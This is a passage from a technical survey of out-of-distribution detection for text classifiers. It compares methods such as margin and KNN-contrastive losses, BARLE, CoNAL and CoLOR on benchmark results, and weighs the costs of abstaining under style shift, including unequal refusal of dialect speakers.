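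About four fifths of the average improvement, however, came from the experiment with SST-2 as familiar text, where the margin loss lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 18.3% to 0.6%. With 20 Newsgroups as familiar text, FPR95 fell only from 7.3% to 6.0%. Replacing confidence with Mahalanobis distance helped far more than adding the margin loss.

Zhou, Liu and Chen count all these pairs as semantic shift, although source and style also change. Their second test removes most of that change by holding out one randomly chosen class of TREC-10 or 20 Newsgroups and training on the rest. They averaged the results of five such trials.

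| Detector | TREC-10 AUROC | TREC-10 FPR95 | 20 Newsgroups AUROC | 20 Newsgroups FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.737 | 56.5% | 0.764 | 80.7% |
| Confidence, margin loss | 0.641 | 66.4% | 0.746 | 82.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.755 | 56.1% | 0.772 | 74.1% |
| Mahalanobis, margin loss | 0.766 | 61.3% | 0.785 | 72.7% |

No detector reached an AUROC of 0.8. The margin loss raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by little more than 0.01, a small difference for five trials with randomly chosen classes, and it made FPR95 worse on TREC-10. It also made the confidence score a worse detector on both datasets. Some held-out newsgroups are closely related to known ones (PC and Mac hardware have separate groups, for example), so the labels may explain part of the difficulty. Even so, the method barely helped detect new classes from a familiar source, although the abstract describes it as near-perfect.

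### The margin loss and changes of source

Chen and colleagues compared both losses under the two shifts, and their results show what the margin loss does improve. The table gives FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance with the smaller RoBERTa.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Cross-entropy only | Supervised contrastive | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 91.3% | 88.1% | 32.6% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 47.8% | 63.1% | 4.7% |
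| Twitter | Jigsaw | 88.5% | 84.5% | 72.5% |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | 96.3% | 94.6% | 96.9% |
| **Background average** | | 81.0% | 82.6% | 51.7% |
| News Category | other classes | 58.2% | 67.0% | 59.3% |
| AG News | other classes | 64.1% | 69.3% | 67.5% |
| ROSTD | unsupported requests | 1.1% | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| CLINC150 | unsupported requests | 12.3% | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| **Semantic average** | | 33.9% | 38.2% | 37.6% |

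Both contrastive losses made the detection of new meaning slightly worse on all four datasets (lower half of the table), which suggests that contrastive training does not direct detectors toward meaning. The margin loss greatly improved the detection of a new background, but almost nine tenths of that improvement comes from the two film-review pairs, whose texts differ greatly in length. On the toxicity pairs, the margin loss helped in one direction and not at all in the other. It may therefore have restored the encoder's sensitivity to length more than its sensitivity to style.

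The margin loss could favour changes of source because Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to displacement in directions where classes are compact. Suppose training pulls same-class texts together and lowers their variance in some direction from 1 to 0.01. A text from a source not used in training might move less, from 2 units away to 1, so its contribution to the squared distance would rise from 4 to 100. A story on a new subject from the same source may share most of the features that the encoder has learned to ignore. If its displacement shrinks in proportion to the familiar texts' spread, from 2 to 0.2, its contribution stays at 4. These numbers are invented, and neither study tested the explanation.

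The near-perfect cross-dataset results also depend on the set-up. When Chen and colleagues used SST-2 as familiar text and datasets for other tasks as unfamiliar text, the margin loss lowered FPR95 from 48.8% to 29.4%, still far above the 0.6% in the earlier study. Their encoder was smaller than the earlier study's, and they used about a tenth as many training texts. With 20 Newsgroups as familiar text, the margin loss raised FPR95 from 15.8% to 18.5%. Its average FPR95 across the two familiar datasets was 24.0%, compared with 17.9% for the pre-trained encoder without fine-tuning.

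### Pulling only neighbours together

Compact classes may be the wrong goal for detecting new meanings. Zhou, Liu and Qiu (2022), in *KNN-Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Domain Intent Classification*, argue that a new kind of request can fall inside the region of a known class as well as between two classes. In the earlier example, a "crime" class consists of police reports and court reports with a gap between them. A loss that pulls the whole class together closes the gap, so a new subject that would have fallen there ends up among familiar texts.

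Their loss pulls each text only toward its $k$ nearest neighbours of the same class, $X_k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{knn}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{z_j\in X_k} -\log\frac{e^{z_i^\top z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{z_q\in I}e^{z_i^\top z_q/\tau}}$$

The set $I$ contains the neighbour $z_j$ and the texts of other classes. It excludes more distant texts of the same class, so the loss neither attracts nor repels them. A small batch would contain few true neighbours, so the method also keeps a queue of several thousand recent embeddings. For detection it uses the local outlier factor, which compares the density of familiar texts around an input with the density around its neighbours. This doesn't require classes to be Gaussian.

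The held-out-class tests used BANKING77 and StackOverflow, a set of programming questions in 20 classes. Zhou, Liu and Qiu kept a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes as familiar and trained BERT on them. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for the unfamiliar texts. The second column below shows results for an earlier supervised contrastive method with the same outlier detector. The last column shows the F1 score from flagging every text as unfamiliar, assuming all classes are equally common.

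| Test | Whole classes pulled together | Neighbours pulled together | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77, 25% known | 0.890 | 0.902 | 0.86 |
| BANKING77, 50% known | 0.804 | 0.836 | 0.67 |
| BANKING77, 75% known | 0.651 | 0.677 | 0.40 |
| StackOverflow, 25% known | 0.845 | 0.927 | 0.86 |
| StackOverflow, 50% known | 0.850 | 0.884 | 0.67 |
| StackOverflow, 75% known | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.40 |

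The neighbour-based loss does better in all six tests and on the unsupported requests in CLINC150, where F1 rose from 0.701 to 0.764. The evidence that it helps with new meanings is better than the evidence for the margin loss. But a detector that flags everything gets 0.86 when 25% of the classes are known, so the scores in that setting are less impressive than they look. On StackOverflow, an older method that learns a boundary around each class came within two points of the neighbour-based method in every test.

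The comparison doesn't isolate the choice of neighbours either. Zhou, Liu and Qiu themselves suggest that the gains on CLINC150 come from the queue, which supplies many more texts of other classes to push away. When they varied only $k$, F1 on unfamiliar texts rose and then fell, which fits their argument, but it changed by only about a point.

The paper also reports how poorly the Gaussian assumption fits. According to the main text, only 57% of CLINC150's classes have Gaussian embeddings after contrastive training. But the appendix describes the measurement as the average share of embedding dimensions that pass a normality test, among the 128 dimensions that pass most easily. The fit is therefore probably worse than 57% suggests.

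### BARLE and artificial changes of background

The methods so far use only the arrangement of the known texts. In *BARLE*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2022) create artificial unfamiliar texts. Their goal is the opposite of semantic detection. They want the detector to flag familiar classes on a new background because they expect classifiers to make more errors there.

1. For each training text, the method picks a position at random, leaving out common function words, and hides the word there.
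2. DistilBERT, a small masked language model, predicts the hidden word. The method draws a replacement from the 100 most probable candidates.
3. It repeats this until it has replaced a set share of the text, for which Duan and colleagues recommend about 10% in short texts and 50% in long ones.
4. The encoder then trains on the originals and the altered copies with three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conS}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conB}}$$

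The first term is cross-entropy on the class labels. The other two have the form of the margin loss above, apart from the constant in front:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left[\frac{1}{|x^+|}\sum_{x'\in x^+}\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|x^-|}\sum_{x'\in x^-}\left(\xi-\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert^2\right)_+\right]$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the embedding, and the losses differ in which texts count as alike ($x^+$) and different ($x^-$). For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{conS}}$, originals of the same class are alike. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{conB}}$, all originals are alike regardless of class, all altered copies are alike, and the two groups are different from each other. The two losses partly conflict, since $\mathcal{L}_{\text{conB}}$ pulls positive and negative reviews together while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{conS}}$ pushes them apart. The weights $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta =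 2.0$ set the relative strength of the two losses.

**Do the altered copies keep their sentiment?** Nothing in the procedure protects words of praise or blame, and in "the movie is brilliant" the hidden word may be "brilliant" itself. The paper prints eight examples from SST-2. The four positive ones all remain positive. "The movie is brilliant, really" becomes "the decor is clean, flawless", for instance. The negative ones fare worse:

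| Original | Altered copy | Still negative? |
|---|---|---|
| "an extremely unpleasant film" | "an extremely sour odor" | yes |
| a complaint that the film is slightly too long | "the lawsuit stalled on a price cheaper than it intended to" | doubtful |
| "without having much dramatic impact" | "without having real economic implications" | doubtful |
| a fragment expressing disappointment with a movie | "this follows by a break in a limited budget" | no |

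Duan and colleagues offer broader evidence that the copies preserve meaning. They scored all originals and copies with a sentiment lexicon and found that the two distributions of scores overlapped closely. But the distributions would also overlap if equal numbers of reviews changed from positive to negative and from negative to positive. Comparing each copy with its own original would show whether this happened.

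A generated copy that loses the original's sentiment weakens the claim that the training contrasts only backgrounds. An awkward copy also weakens it, because the encoder can separate the copy from the original by its awkwardness. Learning to detect awkward text may not help the encoder detect a fluent review of another product.

The tests paired datasets with the same labels. The table gives FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance with the larger RoBERTa. "External text" means that sentences from a translation dataset replaced the altered copies. Yahoo Answers contains questions and answers, and the Amazon reviews cover books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances.

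| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Cross-entropy only | External text | BARLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | AG News | 43.6% | 28.8% | 21.8% |
| Amazon | IMDB | 96.4% | 90.4% | 65.0% |
| Amazon | SST-2 | 41.1% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| SST-2 | Amazon | 4.3% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Amazon books | Amazon kitchen | 88.9% | 92.8% | 89.8% |
| Amazon books | Amazon electronics | 84.0% | 92.3% | 86.6% |
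| Amazon books | Amazon DVDs | 96.1% | 94.0% | 85.7% |

The altered copies work better than external text on nearly every pair. Duan and colleagues found that the copies lie much closer to the familiar texts in the embedding space, so separating them requires finer distinctions. The last three pairs isolate semantic shift best, because all the reviews come from one shop and only the kind of product changes. On these pairs, BARLE still accepts more than 85% of the unfamiliar texts. By that measure it does slightly worse than ordinary training on two of the pairs, although its AUROC is slightly higher on all three. Perplexity is close to chance on these pairs, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.56.

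Duan and colleagues ran an ablation in which they switched off each contrastive loss in turn and averaged the results over four scores. The results favored the background loss, which, used alone, had a higher AUROC than the class-based loss on seven of the eight pairs. The class-based loss did better on Amazon and IMDB (0.641 against 0.621), although the researchers call the background loss's advantage consistent in their appendix.

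The baseline model trained with ordinary cross-entropy accepts surprisingly few IMDB reviews here, only 1.8%, compared with 91.3% in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Duan and colleagues used very low learning rates, at most a tenth of the one in Zhou, Liu and Chen's study. Their encoder may therefore have stayed close to its pre-trained state, in which this pair of datasets is easy to tell apart.

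Duan and colleagues did not test new classes, which they name as a limitation. BARLE shows that training can make a detector more sensitive to background, but its effect on detecting new meaning is unknown.

### Texts from classes that a language model invents

The same idea can serve semantic detection if the artificial texts keep the familiar style and change the subject. Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) set these two requirements for CoNAL, the method in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*. CoNAL prompts GPT-3 with the list of known classes to generate more of the same kind. For AG News, the known labels might be World, Sports and Sci/Tech, and GPT-3 adds "entertainment" or "food". After synonyms of known labels are removed using a thesaurus, a smaller model, GPT-J, writes a text for each remaining new label. Its prompt includes one real example from every known class so that GPT-J copies their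 format and style.

The classifier then trains on the real texts and 100,000 generated ones with a contrastive confidence loss. If $c(x)$ is the confidence score, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}(x_{\text{id}})\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; c(x_{\text{ood}})-c(x_{\text{id}})\right)\right],$$

where $x_{\text{id}}$ is a real text and $x_{\text{ood}}$ a generated one. If the classifier gives a real story a confidence of 0.9 and a generated one 0.6, the second term is zero. If the generated story gets 0.95, the term is 0.05. An older loss, outlier exposure, would penalise 0.6 as well, because it trains the classifier to give every known class the same probability on each generated text.

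The gentler loss matters because many generated texts belong to known classes. Xu, Ren and Jia read 400 texts generated for AG News and judged that about 41% belonged to a new class and about half to a known one. With Business held out, for example, a text generated for the label "relationships" was about the swimmer Michael Phelps and the end of his Olympic career, which fits the known class Sports. On TREC-10, the smallest dataset, outlier exposure with generated texts cut classification accuracy from 96.6% to 71.3%, while the gentler loss kept it at 96.4%.

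Each test held out classes from a single dataset. The datasets were TREC-10, AG News, a set of tweets labelled by emotion, and TACRED, in which a classifier identifies the relation between two entities in a sentence. In TACRED, only the six most common of the 41 relations were treated as familiar. The table gives AUROCs for BERT. Every row except the second uses confidence as the score.

| Training | TREC-10 | AG News | Emotion | TACRED | Average |
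|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.766 | 0.764 | 0.850 | 0.463 | 0.711 |
| Supervised contrastive loss, Mahalanobis | 0.798 | 0.765 | 0.891 | 0.457 | 0.723 |
| Wikipedia text as outliers | 0.810 | 0.781 | 0.903 | 0.452 | 0.741 |
| Generated texts, no new labels | 0.884 | 0.805 | 0.928 | 0.497 | 0.779 |
| Generated texts from new labels (CoNAL) | 0.908 | 0.826 | 0.934 | 0.509 | 0.794 |
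| Real texts of the held-out classes | 0.983 | 0.917 | 0.988 | 0.631 | 0.880 |

Wikipedia articles differ from the training texts in both style and subject, so the classifier can learn to lower its confidence on them from style alone, which helps only a little with new classes. Outliers in the style of the training texts help much more, and those generated without the list of new labels already provide most of the gain.

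A classifier trained this way could learn to recognise GPT-J's writing instead of new subjects. That can't explain the whole improvement, because people wrote all the test texts, both familiar and unfamiliar. The gains depend on whether a language model can predict the new classes from the old ones. Xu, Ren and Jia removed the held-out class's true label from the generated list, but closely related labels remained. When "sadness" was held out, the list still contained "despair" and "disappointment". Such good guesses are useful in a working system, but they make the results weaker evidence for subjects nobody would think to list.

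Better generated outliers would not fully solve the problem on TACRED. CoNAL barely beats chance there, and even training with real texts from the held-out relations reached only 0.631 with the same loss. Xu, Ren and Jia suspect that the classifier learns a shortcut. If a pair of entity types, such as a person and a company, occurs in only one known relation, the classifier may assume that every such pair has that relation.

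*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) continues this line by prompting newer language models for texts that imitate possible shifts in toxicity detection and sentiment classification. It also extends the method to classifiers used in developing language models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The 2025 survey *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* groups such methods under "learning with a background class" and notes that researchers have studied them much less for text than for images. A background class consists of texts from outside the known classes and is unrelated to background shift.

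### Breaking the link between label and nuisance

A classifier can also be confident about text from a new class because it relies on a nuisance feature, meaning a background feature that happens to predict the label in the training data. Suppose the training data has 100 World stories and 100 Sports stories, and the agency AFP supplied 90 of the World stories and 10 of the Sports stories. The classifier may learn that AFP's name indicates World, and then confidently mislabel an AFP story about archaeology as World.

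One remedy is to weight each training text by

$$w = \frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid n)},$$

where $n$ is the nuisance feature, here the agency. An AFP story about world affairs gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and an AFP sports story gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The 90 World stories and the 10 Sports stories from AFP then each count as 50, so the agency no longer predicts the label. The price is that ten stories now carry as much weight as ninety, which makes training less stable.

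This weighting removes a cause of false confidence, but it requires someone to identify the nuisance feature and record it for every text. It also adds no information about new classes. In the flight assistant example, "flight" is equally common in both classes, so all the weights equal 1 and the hotel request still goes undetected. A distance score may still depend on the agency's name, because the weighting doesn't force the encoder to remove it from the embedding.

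*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) studies a harder version of the problem in images and text, where a new class appears while the background of the known classes also changes. In domain adaptation, unlike with the detectors above, the system sees unlabelled examples from the new source during training. The experiments hold out one class at random and split the known classes by attributes recorded in each dataset, so that their background differs between the labelled source data and the new data.

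They also vary the share of the new data that belongs to the new class,

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{texts of the new class}}{\text{texts of the new class} + \text{texts of known classes in the new data}}.$$

If 100 texts belong to the new class and 900 to known classes, $\alpha$ is 0.1. A detector that flags every change of background could then raise 900 false alarms when it is meant to find only the 100 new-class texts.

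## Whether a change of style alone is a reason to abstain

Those 900 alarms are false if a system should answer when a familiar class appears in a new style. Some researchers want it to abstain, because an untested style may lower accuracy without anyone noticing. Others want it to answer, because the correct label is still one of the labels it can choose.

### Two views and their premises

In a footnote, Chen and colleagues defend abstaining on texts in which only the style has changed. They accept that a classifier can label such texts, but say that its accuracy "tends to significantly drop". Where wrong answers are very harmful, they consider it practical to reject all such texts. This argument assumes that accuracy does fall and that an error is much worse than a refusal, but the footnote gives no figures for either.

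Duan and colleagues add that background shift is more common in practice. They credit Arora and colleagues with observing that semantic shift is rare, but Arora and colleagues said this only about inputs meant for a different task. If most unfamiliar texts differ only in style, a detector that flags them all turns away many users, so it matters even more how often the classifier would have been wrong on them. Duan and colleagues measured classification accuracy only on familiar text.

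Duan and colleagues' main example is a manufacturer that wants to know what customers think of its products. Online reviews also discuss shipping and customer service, and they want the detector to flag those reviews as background shift. But a complaint about slow delivery is still negative, and a sentiment classifier may well label it correctly. The problem is counting it as a complaint about the product. If the task is to measure opinions of the product, a delivery complaint is a semantic shift, and the company needs a class for it.

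Yang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a model should handle known classes in new styles and reject only inputs with new meaning. A news classifier whose classes include politics but not archaeology should then label an election tweet as politics and abstain on an archaeology story. This assumes that the classifier still recognises politics in a tweet. If it doesn't, it gives wrong answers without warning.

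The choice between these views can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In the invented example described earlier, detector A reacted mostly to style and detector B mostly to meaning. A was excellent at flagging political tweets, which is a strength on the first view and a fault on the second. If the task is to rank archaeology stories as more unfamiliar than political tweets, A's AUROC is 0.04 and B's is 0.71.

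*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* takes a position between the two. Arora and colleagues suggest domain adaptation, or building models that perform well across domains, when a classifier copes well with a new background. They favour abstaining when errors are especially serious, as in healthcare.

### Accuracy on twelve pairs of datasets

Arora and colleagues measured how accurately their classifiers labelled the unfamiliar texts in the 12 background-shift pairs. The table gives the results in per cent. The last column, also from their results, gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on the new dataset itself.

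| Trained on | Applied to | Own test data | New texts | Change | Trained on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 93.8 | 92.0 | −1.8 | 95.5 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 93.8 | 94.4 | +0.6 | 98.2 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 95.5 | 89.2 | −6.3 | 93.8 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 95.5 | 95.4 | −0.1 | 98.2 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.2 | 88.9 | −9.3 | 93.8 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 98.2 | 93.2 | −5.0 | 95.5 |
| SNLI | RTE | 90.1 | 67.5 | −22.6 | 75.1 |
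| SNLI | MNLI | 90.1 | 77.9 | −12.2 | 84.8 |
| RTE | SNLI | 75.1 | 82.0 | +6.9 | 90.1 |
| RTE | MNLI | 75.1 | 77.3 | +2.2 | 84.8 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 84.8 | 80.4 | −4.4 | 90.1 |
| MNLI | RTE | 84.8 | 76.5 | −8.3 | 75.1 |

Accuracy falls on nine of the 12 pairs, by 0.1 to 22.6 points. The general claim that new styles lower accuracy is therefore a poor guide to any particular case.

Some of the loss occurs because some datasets are harder, not because their text is unfamiliar. The Yelp classifier loses 9.3 points on SST-2 snippets, but even a classifier trained on SST-2 gets only 93.8% of them right. Nearly half of the loss therefore reflects the difficulty of short snippets. The other 4.9 points are a rough estimate of what domain adaptation could recover. On RTE, the MNLI classifier does slightly better than the one trained on RTE, so its 8.3-point loss doesn't show that it handles the new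 source badly.

The comparisons with RTE need some care, because RTE has two labels and the other inference datasets have three. Arora and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. This can only raise the measured accuracy of the SNLI classifier, since confusing those two labels no longer counts as an error. With two labels throughout, its loss on RTE would be at least 22.6 points. The gain from RTE to SNLI is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that always answers "non-entailment" already gets 67% right if SNLI's three labels are equally common.

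These accuracies also suggest that, on background shift, the confidence score may be a poor detector of new sources but a reasonable warning of errors. Arora and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated classifier is confident in its correct answers, so its confidence should be close to chance at detecting texts it labels well. On the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than 6 points, confidence had an AUROC of at least 0.756, and on the other seven it had at most 0.671. Perplexity shows no such pattern. It separates Yelp reviews from SST-2 snippets almost perfectly, although the SST-2 classifier labels those reviews slightly better than its own test data. The evidence is limited, since all 12 pairs come from six datasets.

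### What refusing every shifted text costs

Suppose a system refuses every text from the new dataset. Out of 1,000 texts, it gives up the following:

| Trained on | Refused texts | Correct answers lost | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | 944 | 56 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 889 | 111 |
| SNLI | RTE | 675 | 325 |

The system gives up about 17 correct answers for each error it avoids on Yelp, and about two on RTE. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. If a refusal costs 1, an error costs $C$ and the classifier has accuracy $a$, refusing is cheaper when

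$$(1-a)\,C > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C > \frac{1}{1-a}.$$

Refusing every Yelp review is justified for the SST-2 classifier only if an error is more than 17.9 times as bad as a refusal. The classifier makes errors slightly more often on the familiar SST-2 snippets, so the threshold for refusing all of those is lower, at 16.1. Any ratio that justifies refusing the Yelp reviews as a group therefore also justifies refusing the snippets.

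Refusing is better for the SNLI classifier when an error is more than 3.1 times as bad as a refusal on RTE, or more than 10.1 times as bad on its own test data. If an error is five times as bad, the system should answer the familiar pairs and refuse the RTE pairs. There is also a good case for abstaining when the Yelp classifier receives SST-2 snippets. Its error rate rises from 1.8% to 11.1%, and refusing only the snippets is the better policy whenever an error is between 9 and 56 times as bad as a refusal. The 88.9% accuracy on the snippets is far below what someone who had seen only the Yelp results would expect, even though it may sound acceptable.

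### New topics in a new style

A change of source often brings new classes as well as a new style. Suppose a news classifier receives 1,000 tweets, 900 about its known topics and 100 about archaeology. It labels 94.4% of the known-topic tweets correctly and none of the archaeology tweets, since it has no label for them.

| Policy | Correct answers | Errors | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 850 | 150 | 0 |
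| Refuse every tweet | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Refuse only the new topic | 850 | 50 | 100 |

The last policy removes two thirds of the errors and keeps every correct answer. It requires a detector that can find the archaeology tweets even though all the tweets look unlike the training data.

*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, by Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, addresses this problem with CoLOR (Constrained Learning for Open-set Recognition). They use "background shift" for any change in the distribution of the known classes, including a change in their proportions. CoLOR needs the labelled training texts and unlabelled texts from the new source.

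A simpler method, the domain discriminator, trains a classifier to tell the training collection from the new one and treats texts that look typical of the new one as candidates for the new class. This method can fail. In an invented example, the training collection has 900 news stories and 100 tweets, all on known topics. The new collection has 800 tweets and 100 news stories on known topics, plus 100 archaeology stories.

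1. If the discriminator assigns tweets and archaeology stories to the new collection, it makes 200 mistakes: the 100 training tweets and the 100 known-topic stories in the new collection.
2. If it assigns only the archaeology stories to the new collection, it makes 900 mistakes.
3. It therefore prefers to flag the tweets, although their topics are known.

CoLOR instead looks for a rule $h$ that flags at least a share $\hat{\alpha}$ of the new collection while flagging as few training texts as possible:

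$$\min_h\ \frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{1}[h \text{ flags } x_i] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{j\in T}\mathbf{1}[h \text{ flags } x_j] \ge \hat{\alpha}$$

Here $S$ is the training collection and $T$ is the new one. With $\hat{\alpha} = 0.1$, the best rule flags exactly the 100 archaeology stories, because flagging all the tweets would also flag 100 training texts. Nobody knows the right share in advance, so CoLOR trains ten versions of the detector on one shared representation, with shares between 2% and 45%. It keeps the version that flags the most new texts while flagging fewer than 1% of held-out training texts. The same network also learns to classify the known topics.

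With unlimited data, the discriminator would also rank the archaeology stories highest, because they never occur in training. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that the discriminator can fail to do this with limited data and a very flexible model. In a simplified linear setting, they find conditions under which the discriminator's AUROC is below 0.5 and the constrained rule's is above 0.9. One condition is that the new class is rare.

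### What CoLOR assumes

The guarantee assumes that some classifier can separate the new class from the known ones without error, and that every kind of known-class text in the new collection could also appear in the training data. In the example, the 100 training tweets satisfy the second assumption. Without them, there would be no penalty for flagging tweets, and the rule could no longer distinguish a political tweet from an archaeology story. CoLOR's guarantee therefore covers styles that become more common, but not a style that is entirely new.

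Weaker assumptions are not enough, as Chaudhari and colleagues show with two problems that look identical. Suppose the training data include a few live blogs and a few interview transcripts, and the new collection is half live blogs and half transcripts. Either half could be the new class. The texts are the same in both cases, so no method can be right in both. The separability assumption rules this out, because the new class would resemble some of the training texts.

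### CoLOR's results on text

The text experiment uses Amazon reviews in six product categories. The classifier predicts the category, so sentiment (positive or negative) is a background feature. Chaudhari and colleagues held out each category in turn, used sentiment to shift the background of the others, and repeated this with five random splits. They trained two layers on top of frozen RoBERTa embeddings. The table gives AUROCs for detecting the new category. uPU is an older method that also uses unlabelled new texts, while ARPL uses only the training data.

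| New category | Share of new data | CoLOR | uPU | ARPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital music | 11% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Software | 7% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Musical instruments | 32% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Luxury beauty | 7% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Prime Pantry (groceries) | 18% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Industrial and scientific | 22% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

CoLOR had the best average, 0.79 to uPU's 0.76, but the lead was small compared with the variation between runs. It came first in 16 of the 30 runs. ARPL, which saw no new texts, did better on two categories. On a measure that combines detecting the new category with classifying the known ones, CoLOR only tied with ARPL and one other method, at 0.56.

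The reviews don't fully meet the separability assumption, which may partly explain the gap between these results and those on scene photographs, where CoLOR reached 0.98. The photographs also give the clearest evidence that a changing background makes new classes harder to detect. When Chaudhari and colleagues changed the mix of known scenes, the domain discriminator's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.91.

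Every review in the text experiment comes from the same shop, so the change of background is mild and the experiment provides little evidence about a move from news stories to tweets. CoLOR also can't be used on the first tweet that arrives, because it must already have been trained on a batch of new texts.

### One alarm, two alarms or an estimate of error

An engineer who can't retrain for each new source has to decide what an alarm should trigger. The simplest design uses one alarm for both kinds of shift, as GNOME's combined score does. It suits a system in which a person can easily take over and an error would be very serious, but it can't treat the two kinds differently.

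Separate alarms for style and meaning would allow different responses. A style alarm could prompt the engineer to check a sample of answers by hand while the system keeps answering, and a meaning alarm would make the system abstain. GNOME's two distances could supply these alarms, although each responds somewhat to both kinds of shift. Using two alarms also produces more false alarms. If each independently flags 5% of familiar texts, together they flag 9.75%, so each has to flag fewer of them to keep the total at 5%.

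When many texts arrive from one new source, the engineer could also estimate the error rate directly by having people label a random sample. With 200 labelled texts, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 points for an accuracy of 94.4% and about ±6.5 points for 67.5%. That is easily enough to tell the Yelp case from the RTE case, but not to detect a loss of one or two points.

For a single text, the estimate has to cover both kinds of shift. Let $q$ be the probability that the text belongs to a new class, and $a$ the classifier's accuracy on known classes in that style. Then

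$$P(\text{error}) = 1-(1-q)\,a.$$

If one error is as bad as ten refusals, the system should answer when the probability of error is below 10%. With $a = 0.944$, a tweet with $q = 0.02$ has an error probability of 7.5%, so the system answers. With $q = 0.5$, the error probability is 53%, so it abstains. A new style matters only through its effect on $a$, which can be measured on a labelled sample. Estimating $q$ is harder because most detectors produce distances or likelihoods, which have to be converted into probabilities. Confidence is already a probability, but a classifier can be very confident and wrong in a new domain, as the experiment on machine-written text showed.

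### Unequal refusal across groups

A detector that reacts to style may refuse some people more often than others. If most of the training texts are in standard English, a dialect can look like a new source even when its speakers ask about familiar topics. The usual threshold doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the overall rate of false alarms. Suppose that rate is set at 5%, and that 9,000 of 10,000 familiar texts are in standard English and 1,000 are in a dialect. A detector that flags 2% of the first group and 32% of the second raises 180 + 320 = 500 false alarms. This meets the 5% target, but dialect speakers are refused 16 times as often.

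Arora and colleagues cite measurements of errors, not refusals. Koh and colleagues studied a version of Civil Comments that records whether each comment mentions any of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. An ordinary BERT classifier of toxic comments had a 34.2% drop in accuracy on the worst group compared with the average. Such a classifier may call a comment toxic merely because it mentions an identity. The groups depend on whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it, so the figure doesn't measure how the classifier treats different dialects.

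Arora and colleagues suggest a detector could help by changing the system's behaviour on such comments. They also warn that someone could use the same detector to single out a group and discriminate against it. Even a well-meant refusal, which may spare people a wrong decision, leaves them waiting for a person to decide.

An engineer can find out which effect is larger by recording the refusal rate for each group and having people label a sample of the refused texts. If the classifier would have labelled the refused dialect texts as accurately as the texts it answers, the extra refusals deny dialect users an answer without making the remaining answers more accurate.
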